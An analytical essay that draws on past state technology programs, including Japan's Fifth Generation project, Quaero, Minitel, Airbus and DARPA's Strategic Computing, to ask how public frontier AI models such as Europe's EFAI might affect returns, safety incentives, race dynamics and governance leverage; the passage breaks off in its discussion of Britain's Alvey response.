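# What failed national champion technology programs predict for public frontier AI models

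## What national champion programs and public frontier models are

A national champion program is a state effort to use funding, government purchases or protection to create or sustain a domestic supplier of a technology in which foreign firms lead. Governments have run such programs for computers, aircraft and search engines, and many missed their aims. Some governments now want their own artificial intelligence for much the same reasons. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on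 AI frontier research lab*.

The failure of earlier state-built rivals suggests that state-built AI models will probably also fail to win sales and market share. But a model that never earns back its cost could still change how carefully other developers work, how fast they race, or how much say governments have over the technology, and any of these changes could be for the worse.

Most of the evidence here comes from three older programs. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logical inference. The researchers built working prototypes, but the computer industry moved to cheaper general-purpose machines, and hardly anyone bought the ones the project developed.

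Quaero was a 2005 Franco-German plan to build a European search engine to rival Google. Germany withdrew within two years, and the remaining French-led research program never produced such a rival.

Minitel was an online network run by the French telephone administration. Starting in the early 1980s, it reached millions of homes through terminals that the state gave away. It succeeded in France but sold poorly abroad, and it closed in 2012, long after the web had overtaken it.

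### Champion programs and their neighbors

Governments usually support national champions through state aid, mergers they arrange, preferential purchasing and resistance to foreign takeovers. OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the proceedings of a forum of competition officials, has many examples. In one, the British government used research subsidies to get several domestic firms to merge in 1968, forming the computer maker ICL.

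A champion program differs from other public spending on technology because the state wants a particular supplier, or at least a supplier of a particular nationality, to exist. General research funding doesn't specify who the supplier should be. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes, for example, New York State's Empire AI program, which pays for a computing center in Buffalo and relies on scientists at partner universities for the technical decisions. Nobody intends the program to produce a New York competitor to OpenAI.

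State purchasing more closely resembles a national champion program. An agency that takes the best offer for its own needs is a customer, but it becomes a sponsor when it buys from a domestic firm to keep that firm alive. Brazil did this for Embraer, an aircraft maker that the government founded in 1969 and supported with subsidies and preferential procurement. Embraer succeeded worldwide, and by the time of the OECD forum aircraft were Brazil's top export. Its early years shared features with programs that failed. Someone who studies only the failures will not see that a successful program had the same features, an error called selection on failure.

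Regulation governs how suppliers behave but does not create new ones. One example is a Californian law on advanced AI, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which obliges the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Sitaraman and Parek exclude such rules from their definition of public AI because rules do not build anything. However, the same Californian law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so one statute can both regulate and build.

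### What a frontier model is and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can summarize a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop qualifying when developers release more capable ones.

Lawmakers need something easier to measure, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. Under the Californian law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to decide which general-purpose models carry heavier duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Fixed thresholds soon become outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that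 the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. By mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A state could therefore train a model that counts as "frontier" in California and still be well behind the leaders. The Californian legislature evidently expected this, because the law requires a state department to reassess the definition every year.

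The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work of building a model into stages. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run these examples through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, each time the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, staff train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, which takes less computing power but much more labor. Engineers then add filters, tools and an interface, and keep updating the system after release. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

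Even that figure can mislead a finance ministry, because the training run that produces the finished model follows many others. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only around $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs made up about 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

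A government that budgets for one big run has therefore covered perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the computing bill, unless it can skip the experiments by copying what already works elsewhere, as followers should be able to do. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading American developers in late 2026, and they lead the field. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power the big American laboratories were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

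| Developer | Estimated computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals include the chips that serve customers, so a laboratory without a mass product could operate with fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and a state could in principle do the same, though it would need a large budget. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

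Developers that publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them, trail the leaders. This capability gap is usually measured in months. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. A state model that trails the closed models by more than that is weaker, at least in this field, than one its citizens can already download for free.

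### Who decides and who pays

A public frontier model effort is a project in which a state builds, owns or largely funds a model meant to reach or approach the frontier. Sitaraman and Parek use "public AI" much more broadly, to include chips, data centers and applications. Japan's ABCI, a computing system open to researchers and companies, is public AI but not a public frontier model effort. State ownership of a model is not enough either. The United Arab Emirates has Falcon, for Arabic speakers, and the United States has AuroraGPT, a research assistant. Both have the sensible but different aim of serving particular groups that the market might neglect.

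Efforts that aim at the frontier can take at least six forms. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, but a founding statute or contract can set different terms.

| Form | Who decides on release | Who bears the financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory: the government employs the researchers | The laboratory's director, whom a ministry can overrule | Taxpayers |
| Funded consortium: the state pays a group of firms and institutes to work together | The consortium's board, within the terms of the grant | Public funders and private partners, each up to what they put in |
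| Subsidized company | The company's managers, unless the state has bargained for a veto | Shareholders, and taxpayers for grants and unpaid loans |
| Public option: a public body runs a model alongside private ones, and people choose | The public body | Taxpayers, even if users drift away |
| Nationalized company | Managers whom the government appoints and can dismiss | Taxpayers from the purchase onward; former owners too, if the price was low |
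| One centralized project: a state or group of states puts its whole effort into a single organization | A governing council, or the head of government | The participating treasuries, in whatever shares they agreed |

One organization can be both a "public option" and a "state laboratory", because the first term describes how people get access to a model and the second describes who makes it. EFAI looks most like a consortium, but it is a borderline case under the definition. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The public side contributes computing time, so whether the states "largely fund" EFAI depends on what that time is worth.

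One precedent for nationalization is the British Steel Corporation, which the British government formed in 1967 by buying and merging the country's fourteen largest steel companies. The best-known model for the centralized form is CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI" with one hub for staff and up to five for computing. The computing alone would cost €35 billion over three years.

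Formal ownership doesn't always show who decides whether to release a model. A government can delay a private company's release through security rules or a large defense contract without owning any shares. In the Emirates, as Sitaraman and Parek describe, members of the ruling families invest in AI companies as private persons and also head the agencies that guide regulation, so an outsider could hardly tell whether someone had approved a model as an investor or as an official. The decision matters more when the operator publishes the weights, because neither the company nor the government can then recall them, whereas an operator that keeps the weights private can quickly withdraw a faulty model.

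The table's last column covers only money. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss no matter who paid to train the model, unless a law or a court makes the developer pay.

### Safety incentives, race dynamics and governance leverage

A safety incentive is anything that makes a developer gain or lose by taking more care over the harm its model could do. If testers find, a week before launch, that a new model gives usable help with breaking into a bank's network, a company that spends a month on repairs may lose subscribers to a rival that did not wait. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, which made the case for the European laboratory before it launched, rests partly on the hope that a public-private non-profit would escape this pressure to "release or perish". It might, since a state laboratory has few subscribers to lose.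 But a minister may have promised a launch before the election, and the bank may find the state harder to sue than a company.

Race dynamics are the ways a developer's beliefs about its rivals affect how fast and how carefully it works. After Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, the United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programs within about three years, before anyone could know whether the Japanese machines would be any good. Similarly, an AI company may shorten its safety tests if it thinks a state laboratory is three months behind, but it will probably take no notice if it thinks the gap is three years.

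Governance leverage is a state's power to get developers or other states to accept rules, access terms or limits they would not otherwise accept. Suppose a health ministry wants its own inspectors to test a foreign model before hospitals use it, and the developer refuses. A ministry with no adequate substitute will probably sign anyway, while one with a decent model at home can turn the contract down. This is what the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) calls sovereignty as defense. A country can also use AI to extend its influence abroad, but only if it is already strong in the technology or has capital to spare. A state may also get leverage from something other than a model. The French administration had leverage over Minitel's service providers because it ran the network through which they reached their customers.

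## Why poor economic returns do not settle the other questions

Critics of state-built AI often argue from the record of earlier programs. In 2024 Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publication, described the idea of a British "sovereign LLM" (a large language model under national control) as a costlier chatbot version of Quaero. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, gives a similar account of the Human Brain Project. The European Commission launched that project in 2013 with an initial €600 million and the goal of simulating a human brain within ten years. The project missed that goal, while DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, became a leader in AI.

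In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. National champion programs lose money.
2. Public AI models are national champion programs.
3. So public AI models will not matter.

The premises support only a prediction that public AI models will lose money. Concluding that the models "will not matter" requires a further premise, that a program without an economic return has no other effect worth caring about. People who make the argument seldom state this premise, and some don't believe it. Air Street suggests several tests for public spending on technology. One of them, which it calls "insurance", is based on how likely a foreign supplier is to cut off access and whether the investment would help if it did. A program could pass that test without earning anything.

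A program generally doesn't have to make money to have other effects. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs without any paying customers. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, failed commercially but affected American policy years before it flew. The US government had been funding feasibility studies of a supersonic airliner since 1961, but its effort gained momentum only in June 1963, when Pan American took options on six Concordes. The Americans were reacting to sales they expected, so a program may need to look promising for a while to have this kind of influence.

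The same thing happens with ordinary subsidies. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, an International Monetary Fund article by Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), draws on a database of more than 52,000 government interventions in 75 countries since 2009. It reports that when one country subsidizes a strategic sector, others frequently follow. Governments that follow quickly can't yet know whether the first subsidy will pay off.

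### Evidence on returns

The claim that champion programs lose money has better support than the missing premise, though the evidence is more mixed than the critics suggest.

*Lessons from Past Industrial Policies* (Alvarez, Gallezot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French Treasury, compared policies in China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1945 to 2000. The study mainly judged a policy by whether the firm or product it supported won a market and held its share after the support ended. Where the government was the only customer, the study also allowed a policy to be judged by whether the government got the technology it wanted.

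They identified four conditions that favored success:

- There was a credible market, or a government willing to be the market.
- Supported firms faced competition or strict targets. South Korean firms, for example, kept their cheap loans only if they exported.
- Governments left the choice of technology open until late.
- A research base existed before the industry did.

France began the Calcul Plan in 1966 to create a French computer industry that could compete with IBM. The government concentrated its support on one company, CII, which brought out a range of general-purpose computers in 1969 that were incompatible with IBM's. Private firms did not want them, and the main buyers were the French public sector, French-speaking African countries and communist countries. The government gave up the plan in 1975.

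The French nuclear program of the 1970s went much better. France's atomic energy commission had developed its own reactor and wanted the country to use it, but the state electricity company, EDF, preferred an American design already proven elsewhere. The government sided with EDF. Within ten years the program had installed three-quarters of the nuclear capacity France has today.

This comparison helps explain why some programs do better than others but does not measure returns. A firm can keep its market share after the subsidies stop without ever earning back what taxpayers spent on it.

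*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) looks more closely at costs and benefits through detailed histories of six American federal programs: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that the investment in satellites had paid off handsomely. She also considered solar cells a technical success, even though they had not produced a large industry, and called the other four programs failures.

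But Cohen called them failures because officials had carried on after learning that the projects probably would not work. She thought it unfair to judge them by whether they had lost money. Her clearest example is the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. In the 1960s the case for it rested on fast-growing demand for electricity, a shortage of uranium and a booming market for conventional reactors. By 1975 none of these held. The government nevertheless spent eight more years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee. Contracts for the plant were spread across the country, and the government cut back on research to pay the rising bills.

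One or two successes out of six is a poor record. It is also a very small sample, and nobody drew it at random.

Economists used to have a larger body of statistical evidence against industrial policy. Across many industries, those that received more subsidy or protection tended to perform worse. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of the research, explain why this pattern proves little. In their model, an industry's performance is

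g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is how well the industry could do under ideal conditions. θ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the market failure that makes private firms invest less than would be good for society. The subsidy s, also between 0 and 1, offsets part of that failure. The last term is the cost of the subsidy, which rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows, and φ is larger when the government is less competent.

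In a hypothetical example, let A be 10 and the cost of the subsidy be 5s², so that the best subsidy equals θ. An industry with a small market failure of 0.2 gets a subsidy of 0.2 and scores 8.2, where it would have scored 8.0 without help. One with a market failure of 0.6 gets a subsidy of 0.6 and scores 5.8, where it would have scored 4.0. Both subsidies helped, and the larger one helped more. But the more heavily subsidized industry still scores lower, so someone comparing only the two final scores might conclude that subsidies do harm. A government handing out money to its friends would produce the same negative correlation, so we cannot tell a good policy from a corrupt one by the correlation alone.

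Researchers have recently tried to avoid this problem by studying support that governments gave for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. One of the three reviewers, Nathan Lane, studied South Korea's drive into heavy industry and chemicals in the 1970s. Its leaders started the drive because they feared for the country's military security, and the World Bank would not fund it. Output and productivity rose in the industries the government chose, and firms that bought from them also benefited. Other researchers found that American military research in the Second World War shaped where innovation happened for decades, and that spending on the Apollo moon program raised local manufacturing output.

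Juhász and colleagues conclude that the newer work is more favorable to industrial policy than the old, but they acknowledge its limits. Most of these studies show that a policy moved activity in the intended direction, not that it was worth the money. Many compare places within one country, so they provide little evidence about the whole economy. The entire long-run effect of the wartime research came from the 5% of places that were already the most innovative in 1930, which is discouraging for a government that hopes to build an industry where little exists.

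Jakubik and colleagues' findings are even less favorable. Targeted sectors tend to become more competitive, but only briefly and mostly where they were already strong. Subsidized firms keep investing more, but the gains in output and productivity fade quickly and can reverse within a few years.

A state that starts well behind in AI and tries to sell its model against the leaders should therefore expect to lose money. The evidence for expecting a loss is weaker when a state builds a model mainly for its own ministries and hospitals. Such a project is only partly a champion program, because the government is also the customer. Alvarez and colleagues found that France had some of its greatest successes in markets where the government was the customer, such as defense, space and high-speed trains.

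### Airbus and selection on failure

Airbus had many of the features that critics blame for the failures. France and Germany founded it in 1970 to challenge the American companies that dominated the airliner market. Several governments paid for it, and several countries shared the work. Governments lent it money for new aircraft at better than commercial rates, and Airbus repaid these loans, known as "launch aid", out of sales. By 2018 this aid had passed $22 billion, according to American Compass (2023), an American advocacy group.

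Airbus also lost money for about twenty years before its first operating profit, which American Compass dates to 1990 and Alvarez and colleagues date to 1991. In 1977 it won its first American customer, Eastern Airlines, by letting the airline try four planes for one dollar. A study of European industrial policy written in 1985 could easily have counted Airbus among the failures.

Unidata, a consortium of French, German and Dutch companies formed in 1973 to build computers that could rival IBM's, resembled Airbus in several of these ways and collapsed within two years. Quaero also began as a Franco-German project, and President Chirac, its main advocate, cited Airbus as the precedent. Airbus, Concorde, Unidata and Quaero all involved cooperation between countries and an American rival, so looking only at the last three could give the false impression that these features doom a project.

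This is selection on failure, as with Embraer. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), retested the arguments of three well-known political science studies that had looked only at cases with the outcome of interest. The conclusions of all three changed when the cases were chosen without regard to outcome.

Picking only successes also biases the conclusion, in the opposite direction. Monck (2025), in *Europe's great tech mirage*, uses Airbus to argue that Europe should back its own firms in AI and quantum computing. But one success cannot show that the method usually works, or which part of it mattered. *How Airbus took off* (Works in Progress, 2025) credits the company's focus on its customers. Airbus made its first plane smaller at the request of Air France and Lufthansa, and replaced a British engine with a cheaper American one, although Britain left the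 project as a result. This explanation is plausible, since Concorde's designers gave much less thought to what airlines could afford, but it is based on comparing one success with a handful of failures.

The economist Paul Seabright gives more weight to the industry. Building airliners has very high fixed costs, the cost of each plane falls as production grows, and airlines' needs are fairly simple to specify. Seabright argues in *National and European Champions* that persistence and unlimited funding can work under these conditions, whereas most kinds of software reward flexibility.

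Airbus also shows that a program's economic return does not measure its effect on others. In a 1995 simulation, Seabright and Damien Neven estimated that Airbus would earn a comfortable return on the public money behind it. But most of the gain came from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made, and passengers and airlines benefited only modestly, so the return was much less impressive for the world as a whole than for Europe.

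### How much three cases can support

We cannot estimate how often national champion programs fail from the Fifth Generation project, Quaero and Minitel. People remember the first two because they disappointed, so including them biases the sample toward failure. Choosing three programs at random would not help much, because even if only half of all champion programs failed, all three would be failures one time in eight. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn against choosing a very small number of cases at random for this sort of reason.

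The cases are much better suited to testing the missing premise, because it is a general claim about programs that did not earn a return, and one clear exception is enough to refute it. If officials in Washington spent more on computing because of a Japanese project that sold almost no machines, then a program can affect a race without earning a return.

American spending may have followed a foreign program without being caused by it, since Washington might have spent the money anyway. A good case study therefore covers what officials knew at the time, the reasons they gave in private and in public, and whether plans already existed before the foreign program began. This evidence can help establish what would have happened without the program. It can also reveal the mechanism that led to the spending, such as fear of losing a military advantage, and researchers can then ask whether the same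 mechanism would operate with AI.

A case study of this kind doesn't show how often the effect occurs. Historians write about the programs that alarmed other governments, and there were probably others that nobody abroad noticed. Three cases can therefore show that the effect could happen and how, but not that it is likely.

### When losses do matter

Poor returns can still matter for safety, race dynamics and governance leverage, because a program without revenue depends on continued outside funding. The VFW-Fokker 614, a German-Dutch passenger jet, sold poorly, and the project collapsed when the governments withdrew their aid in 1977. A state AI model could lose its funding in the same way. It would then soon fall behind the leading models, and any bargaining power that depended on it would shrink.

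How soon this happens depends on politics as well as revenue. Clinch River kept its funding for eight years after the case for it had collapsed. Seabright knows of no rigorous evidence that politicians choose projects worse than private executives do, but finds that politicians are much more reluctant to close one that has failed. Politicians also sometimes close a good project too soon. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development*, a 2026 report, warns that automatic end dates can stop a policy before its benefits appear. Cohen recalled that when the price of oil dropped, American politicians lost interest in alternative energy and its funding fell sharply, though the research was no less promising.

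Security fears seem to prolong government funding. Noll, who co-wrote *The Technology Pork Barrel*, notes that new threats such as the Cold War generally raised American federal research budgets, and that major shifts in security priorities affected spending for a decade or more. A model that a government values as protection against a foreign cutoff might therefore keep its funding through years of losses that would end a prestige project.

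The three questions also differ in how long a program has to last to have an effect. A rival can speed up after a state announces a program, and canceling the program later doesn't restore the time the rival has already cut from its safety tests. Bargaining power lasts only as long as the domestic model is good enough to use. Because the leading models keep improving, the state has to keep paying for new domestic models.

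Dependence on political funding could affect safety while the program is still running. Cohen thought governments tend to rush research, and gave the space shuttle and conventional nuclear power as examples. She also said that researchers learn to make projects big because small ones are easier to cut. The managers of a state AI laboratory with few users might likewise feel they need an impressive launch before the next budget.

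The reason a state model loses money matters more for a government's bargaining power than the size of the loss. CII's computers lost money because private firms had little use for them, and a state model that lost money for the same reason would give a government little to bargain with. But a model can also lose money because the government gives it away, and a free model that millions of people rely on might provide considerable leverage. Air Street complains that governments often spend enough for a project to seem expensive but too little for it to succeed. A state that did this with AI would probably get neither revenue nor bargaining power, though it might still alarm its rivals.

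## The Fifth Generation project and the programs it provoked

By the late 1970s Japan's computer makers had nearly caught up with their Western rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to decide what to support next. Its earlier programs had helped companies master technology that already existed abroad. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, recalls in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that officials now wanted Japan to contribute something original to science and accepted that this would be riskier. They also hoped to answer the complaint that Japan lived off other countries' ideas.

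JIPDEC, a non-profit computing center founded with MITI's support, spent three years from 1979 studying the options, and its committees met more than a hundred times. MITI announced the project at a conference in October 1981, when it also had national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of components. The planners wanted the fifth to differ in what it could do, by understanding speech, reasoning about a problem and explaining its conclusions. They expected it to translate documents, make office workers more productive and ease a shortage of good software.

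### Programming in logic

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer finds the answer by searching for a proof. Suppose the programmer enters two facts, that Aiko is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi, and a rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. If a user asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the computer searches for Yumi's parent, Ken, and then for Ken's parent, Aiko. Engineers measured the speed of logic programming machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

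This approach suited the AI of the time. The most promising products were expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. Logic programming also seemed to suit parallel computers. Most computers had a single processor that finished each step, including moving data to and from memory, before starting the next. Many engineers expected this design to reach a speed limit. With a logic program, different processors could in principle try different rules at the same time.

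MITI's planners chose logic programming as the link between AI and parallel hardware. They aimed to build a "parallel inference machine" with about 1,000 processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. The fastest logic programming system at the time performed a few tens of thousands, so even the lower target required a speed-up of several thousand times.

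The researchers started with Prolog, a logic language developed in Europe. A Prolog system tries rules one after another and goes back to its last choice whenever it reaches a dead end, and the language had no good way to coordinate many processors. So the researchers turned to newer languages by Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro, in which each rule begins with a test. The computer can run several tests at once, but when one succeeds, it commits to that rule and drops the others. This makes the processors much easier to coordinate, but a programmer who wants every possible answer has to write that search separately because the computer doesn't return to the rules it dropped.

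The project's main language, KL1, followed this design. Furukawa, who also contributed to the personal perspectives in *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 1993), thought the invention behind KL1 mattered more to the project's success than anything else. With the language settled, one group could build the hardware while another wrote the software.

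### ICOT's staff and budget

MITI set up a laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which began work in April 1982. Eight companies lent it researchers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. Odagiri (1997) judged in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* that this arrangement suited a country where researchers seldom changed employers, because the loaned researchers took what they learned back to their companies.

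Most of the companies were unenthusiastic. The ministry had hoped they would match its funding, but they sent only staff, and the government paid for them too, according to Ray (1993), *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, a study for a Japanese government institute.

Published figures for the staff and the budget differ mainly because they measure different things. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives around 100 young engineers. ICOT had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 at the end of 1990. Because of turnover, 184 people worked there in the first ten years, all of them under 35.

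Ishikawa puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, which agrees with the yearly budgets that JIPDEC published for 1982 to 1992. A later estimate of nearly ¥57 billion includes follow-up work through 1994. The dollar figures vary more. Ishikawa's $417 million is based on a single rate of about 130 yen to the dollar, but a dollar was worth about 215 yen when the project began. Converting each year's budget at the rate JIPDEC used for that year gives about $327 million.

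### What the project delivered

ICOT's first machine, a workstation for writing logic programs, ran at about 35,000 logical inferences per second. ICOT distributed around 100 of these workstations as research tools. The next model was ten times as fast and a sixth of the size. ICOT built its parallel machines last, and the three largest it showed at its closing conference in June 1992 had 256 processors each, about a quarter of the planned number.

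*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), an evaluation by two American computer scientists, reports that the project's machines reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range. Feigenbaum and Shrobe also considered KL1 an excellent system for programming parallel machines in logic. But nobody outside the laboratory used the project's applications, which included programs for legal reasoning and proving theorems. Feigenbaum and Shrobe concluded that the computer makers lost interest because the project produced no steady supply of applications that customers found useful and relied on a language outside the mainstream.

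NEC left its logo off the equipment it showed at the 1992 conference, according to Japanese press reports that Ray cites. The company had sold one product from the project, a system for managing airline crews, but that system used conventional technology from the first phase. The government offered ICOT's software free to anyone, including foreigners. It also paid for extra time, and researchers spent some of it rewriting their programs for ordinary computers.

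### The bet on one approach

MITI committed to logic programming and specialized hardware before the personal computer market took off. Once companies were selling general-purpose processors in huge numbers, they could afford to improve them every year, and machines ICOT had designed for one kind of program soon lost their advantage. Other American companies built parallel computers that did not depend on logic programming. Some researchers were returning to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. ICOT's plan did not include neural networks, the technology used in today's frontier models.

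ICOT could see some of this happening by the mid-1980s, but it continued partly because of how it was funded. *Nature* reported in 1992 that MITI could not easily change its plans because it had told the Ministry of Finance it would build a 1,000-processor machine. By contrast, a smaller laboratory in Munich, which three European computer companies set up in 1984 without government funding, adjusted its work as circumstances changed.

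Like the Japanese planners, Robert Kahn, who planned the American program described below, failed to foresee how much personal computers would matter. ICOT's inability to correct this mistake easily hurt it more than the mistake itself. MITI evidently drew the same conclusion, because its next computing program began with several approaches and delayed choosing between them. The French Treasury study also found that this policy favors success. Governments now backing a single new AI architecture are taking a similar risk.

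ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, argued in 1992 that parallel processing would be central to future computers. He was right, but this didn't happen until the 2000s, when single processors stopped getting much faster. The parallel chips that came to dominate were graphics processors, which do large amounts of simple arithmetic at once and were not designed for logic programming.

In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation in ICOT's own archive, Treleaven considers the planning more valuable than anything ICOT built. MITI had brought together Japan's leading experts, collected advice from around the world and given the resulting plan to Japanese companies. Treleaven's verdict is generous, since much of the plan proved wrong, but it may help explain why foreign governments paid so much attention to a project that had not yet built anything.

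### Washington's response

The best-known warning came in 1983, ten years before Feigenbaum's evaluation with Shrobe, when he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They urged the US government to meet the Japanese challenge and argued that computers were turning from calculating machines into reasoning machines. Carchidi, in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, thinks the book helps explain why the Japanese project influenced Congress so strongly when it considered new money for military computing.

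But the Pentagon's plans predated the book, and some predated the Japanese announcement. In 1979 Kahn took charge of the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on condition that its budget would grow. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were close to major advances, and that cuts in the mid-1970s had left university researchers short of money. By 1982 his office's budget had recovered to $82 million, but he wanted hundreds of millions more. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Roland and Philip Shiman (2002), traces his campaign draft by draft.

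Kahn took his idea to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, in the fall of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its own plan. Cooper came to believe the Japanese project was no major threat. He thought its main purpose was machine translation, and he doubted its choice of technology. But he saw it as what Roland calls "a potent political lever" for getting money out of Congress.

Others were sincerely alarmed. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, feared that Japan would take American advances to market first. He wrote to the heads of computer companies and lobbied the Pentagon's scientific advisers. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was also worried.

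In September 1982 Kahn completed a proposal for a six-year program costing between $648 million and $730 million. He justified it mainly by competition with Japan. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He argued that they had overtaken the Americans in memory chips within a decade and must not do the same in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

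The Fifth Generation project was much smaller than Kahn's warning suggested. MITI spent about $38 million on it in the first three years, less than half of what Kahn's office received in 1982 alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Kahn's office also funded work outside AI and Japanese companies had their own research budgets.

Members of Congress told Cooper in private that they liked the idea but needed a clearer case for it, so Cooper asked for military applications. Kahn's new draft, finished in May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main outside threat. The first phase would cost $689 million, close to the middle of his earlier range.

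The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), appeared on 28 October and opened with defense needs. DARPA promised three demonstrations: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. By 1993 it had spent about $1 billion on the program, roughly three times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.

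The Strategic Computing Initiative never produced the machine intelligence that Kahn and Cooper had promised, although it advanced speech recognition, computer vision and parallel computing. Kahn wanted to fund broad research and let uses emerge, while Cooper wanted specific military products to guide the research. They never fully settled the disagreement. By 1988 DARPA had lowered its ambitions.

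Critics of the program warned in 1984 that military AI would create "a false sense of security", because it could act wrongly in situations nobody had anticipated. American officials had used Japan's project to argue for building AI for the battlefield, though that project had no military purpose.

### The MCC consortium

Cooper and Kahn toured American companies to win support and came back complaining that industry was indifferent. But companies were already organizing their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint laboratory that settled in Austin, Texas.

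MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Each paid $150,000 to join and then chose which research to support. The entry fee later rose to $1 million. The companies put about $300 million into MCC over the next eight years. Many were wary of government money because of the paperwork and interference that came with it, which may be why Cooper found them so unenthusiastic about his proposal.

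Rival companies that worked together also risked prosecution for restricting competition. IBM and AT&T, which had recently been through antitrust cases, stayed out of MCC. In 1984 Congress relaxed the law on joint research, and by 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered with the government. The 1984 change in the law outlasted both the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing.

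### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain first considered joining Japan's project. Its only large computer maker, ICL, already depended on links with Fujitsu, and a British delegation attended the October 1981 conference to explore cooperation. The delegation learned that Japan saw little need for British hardware and was mainly interested in British academic research, especially in AI. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reportedly compared the prospect to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner".

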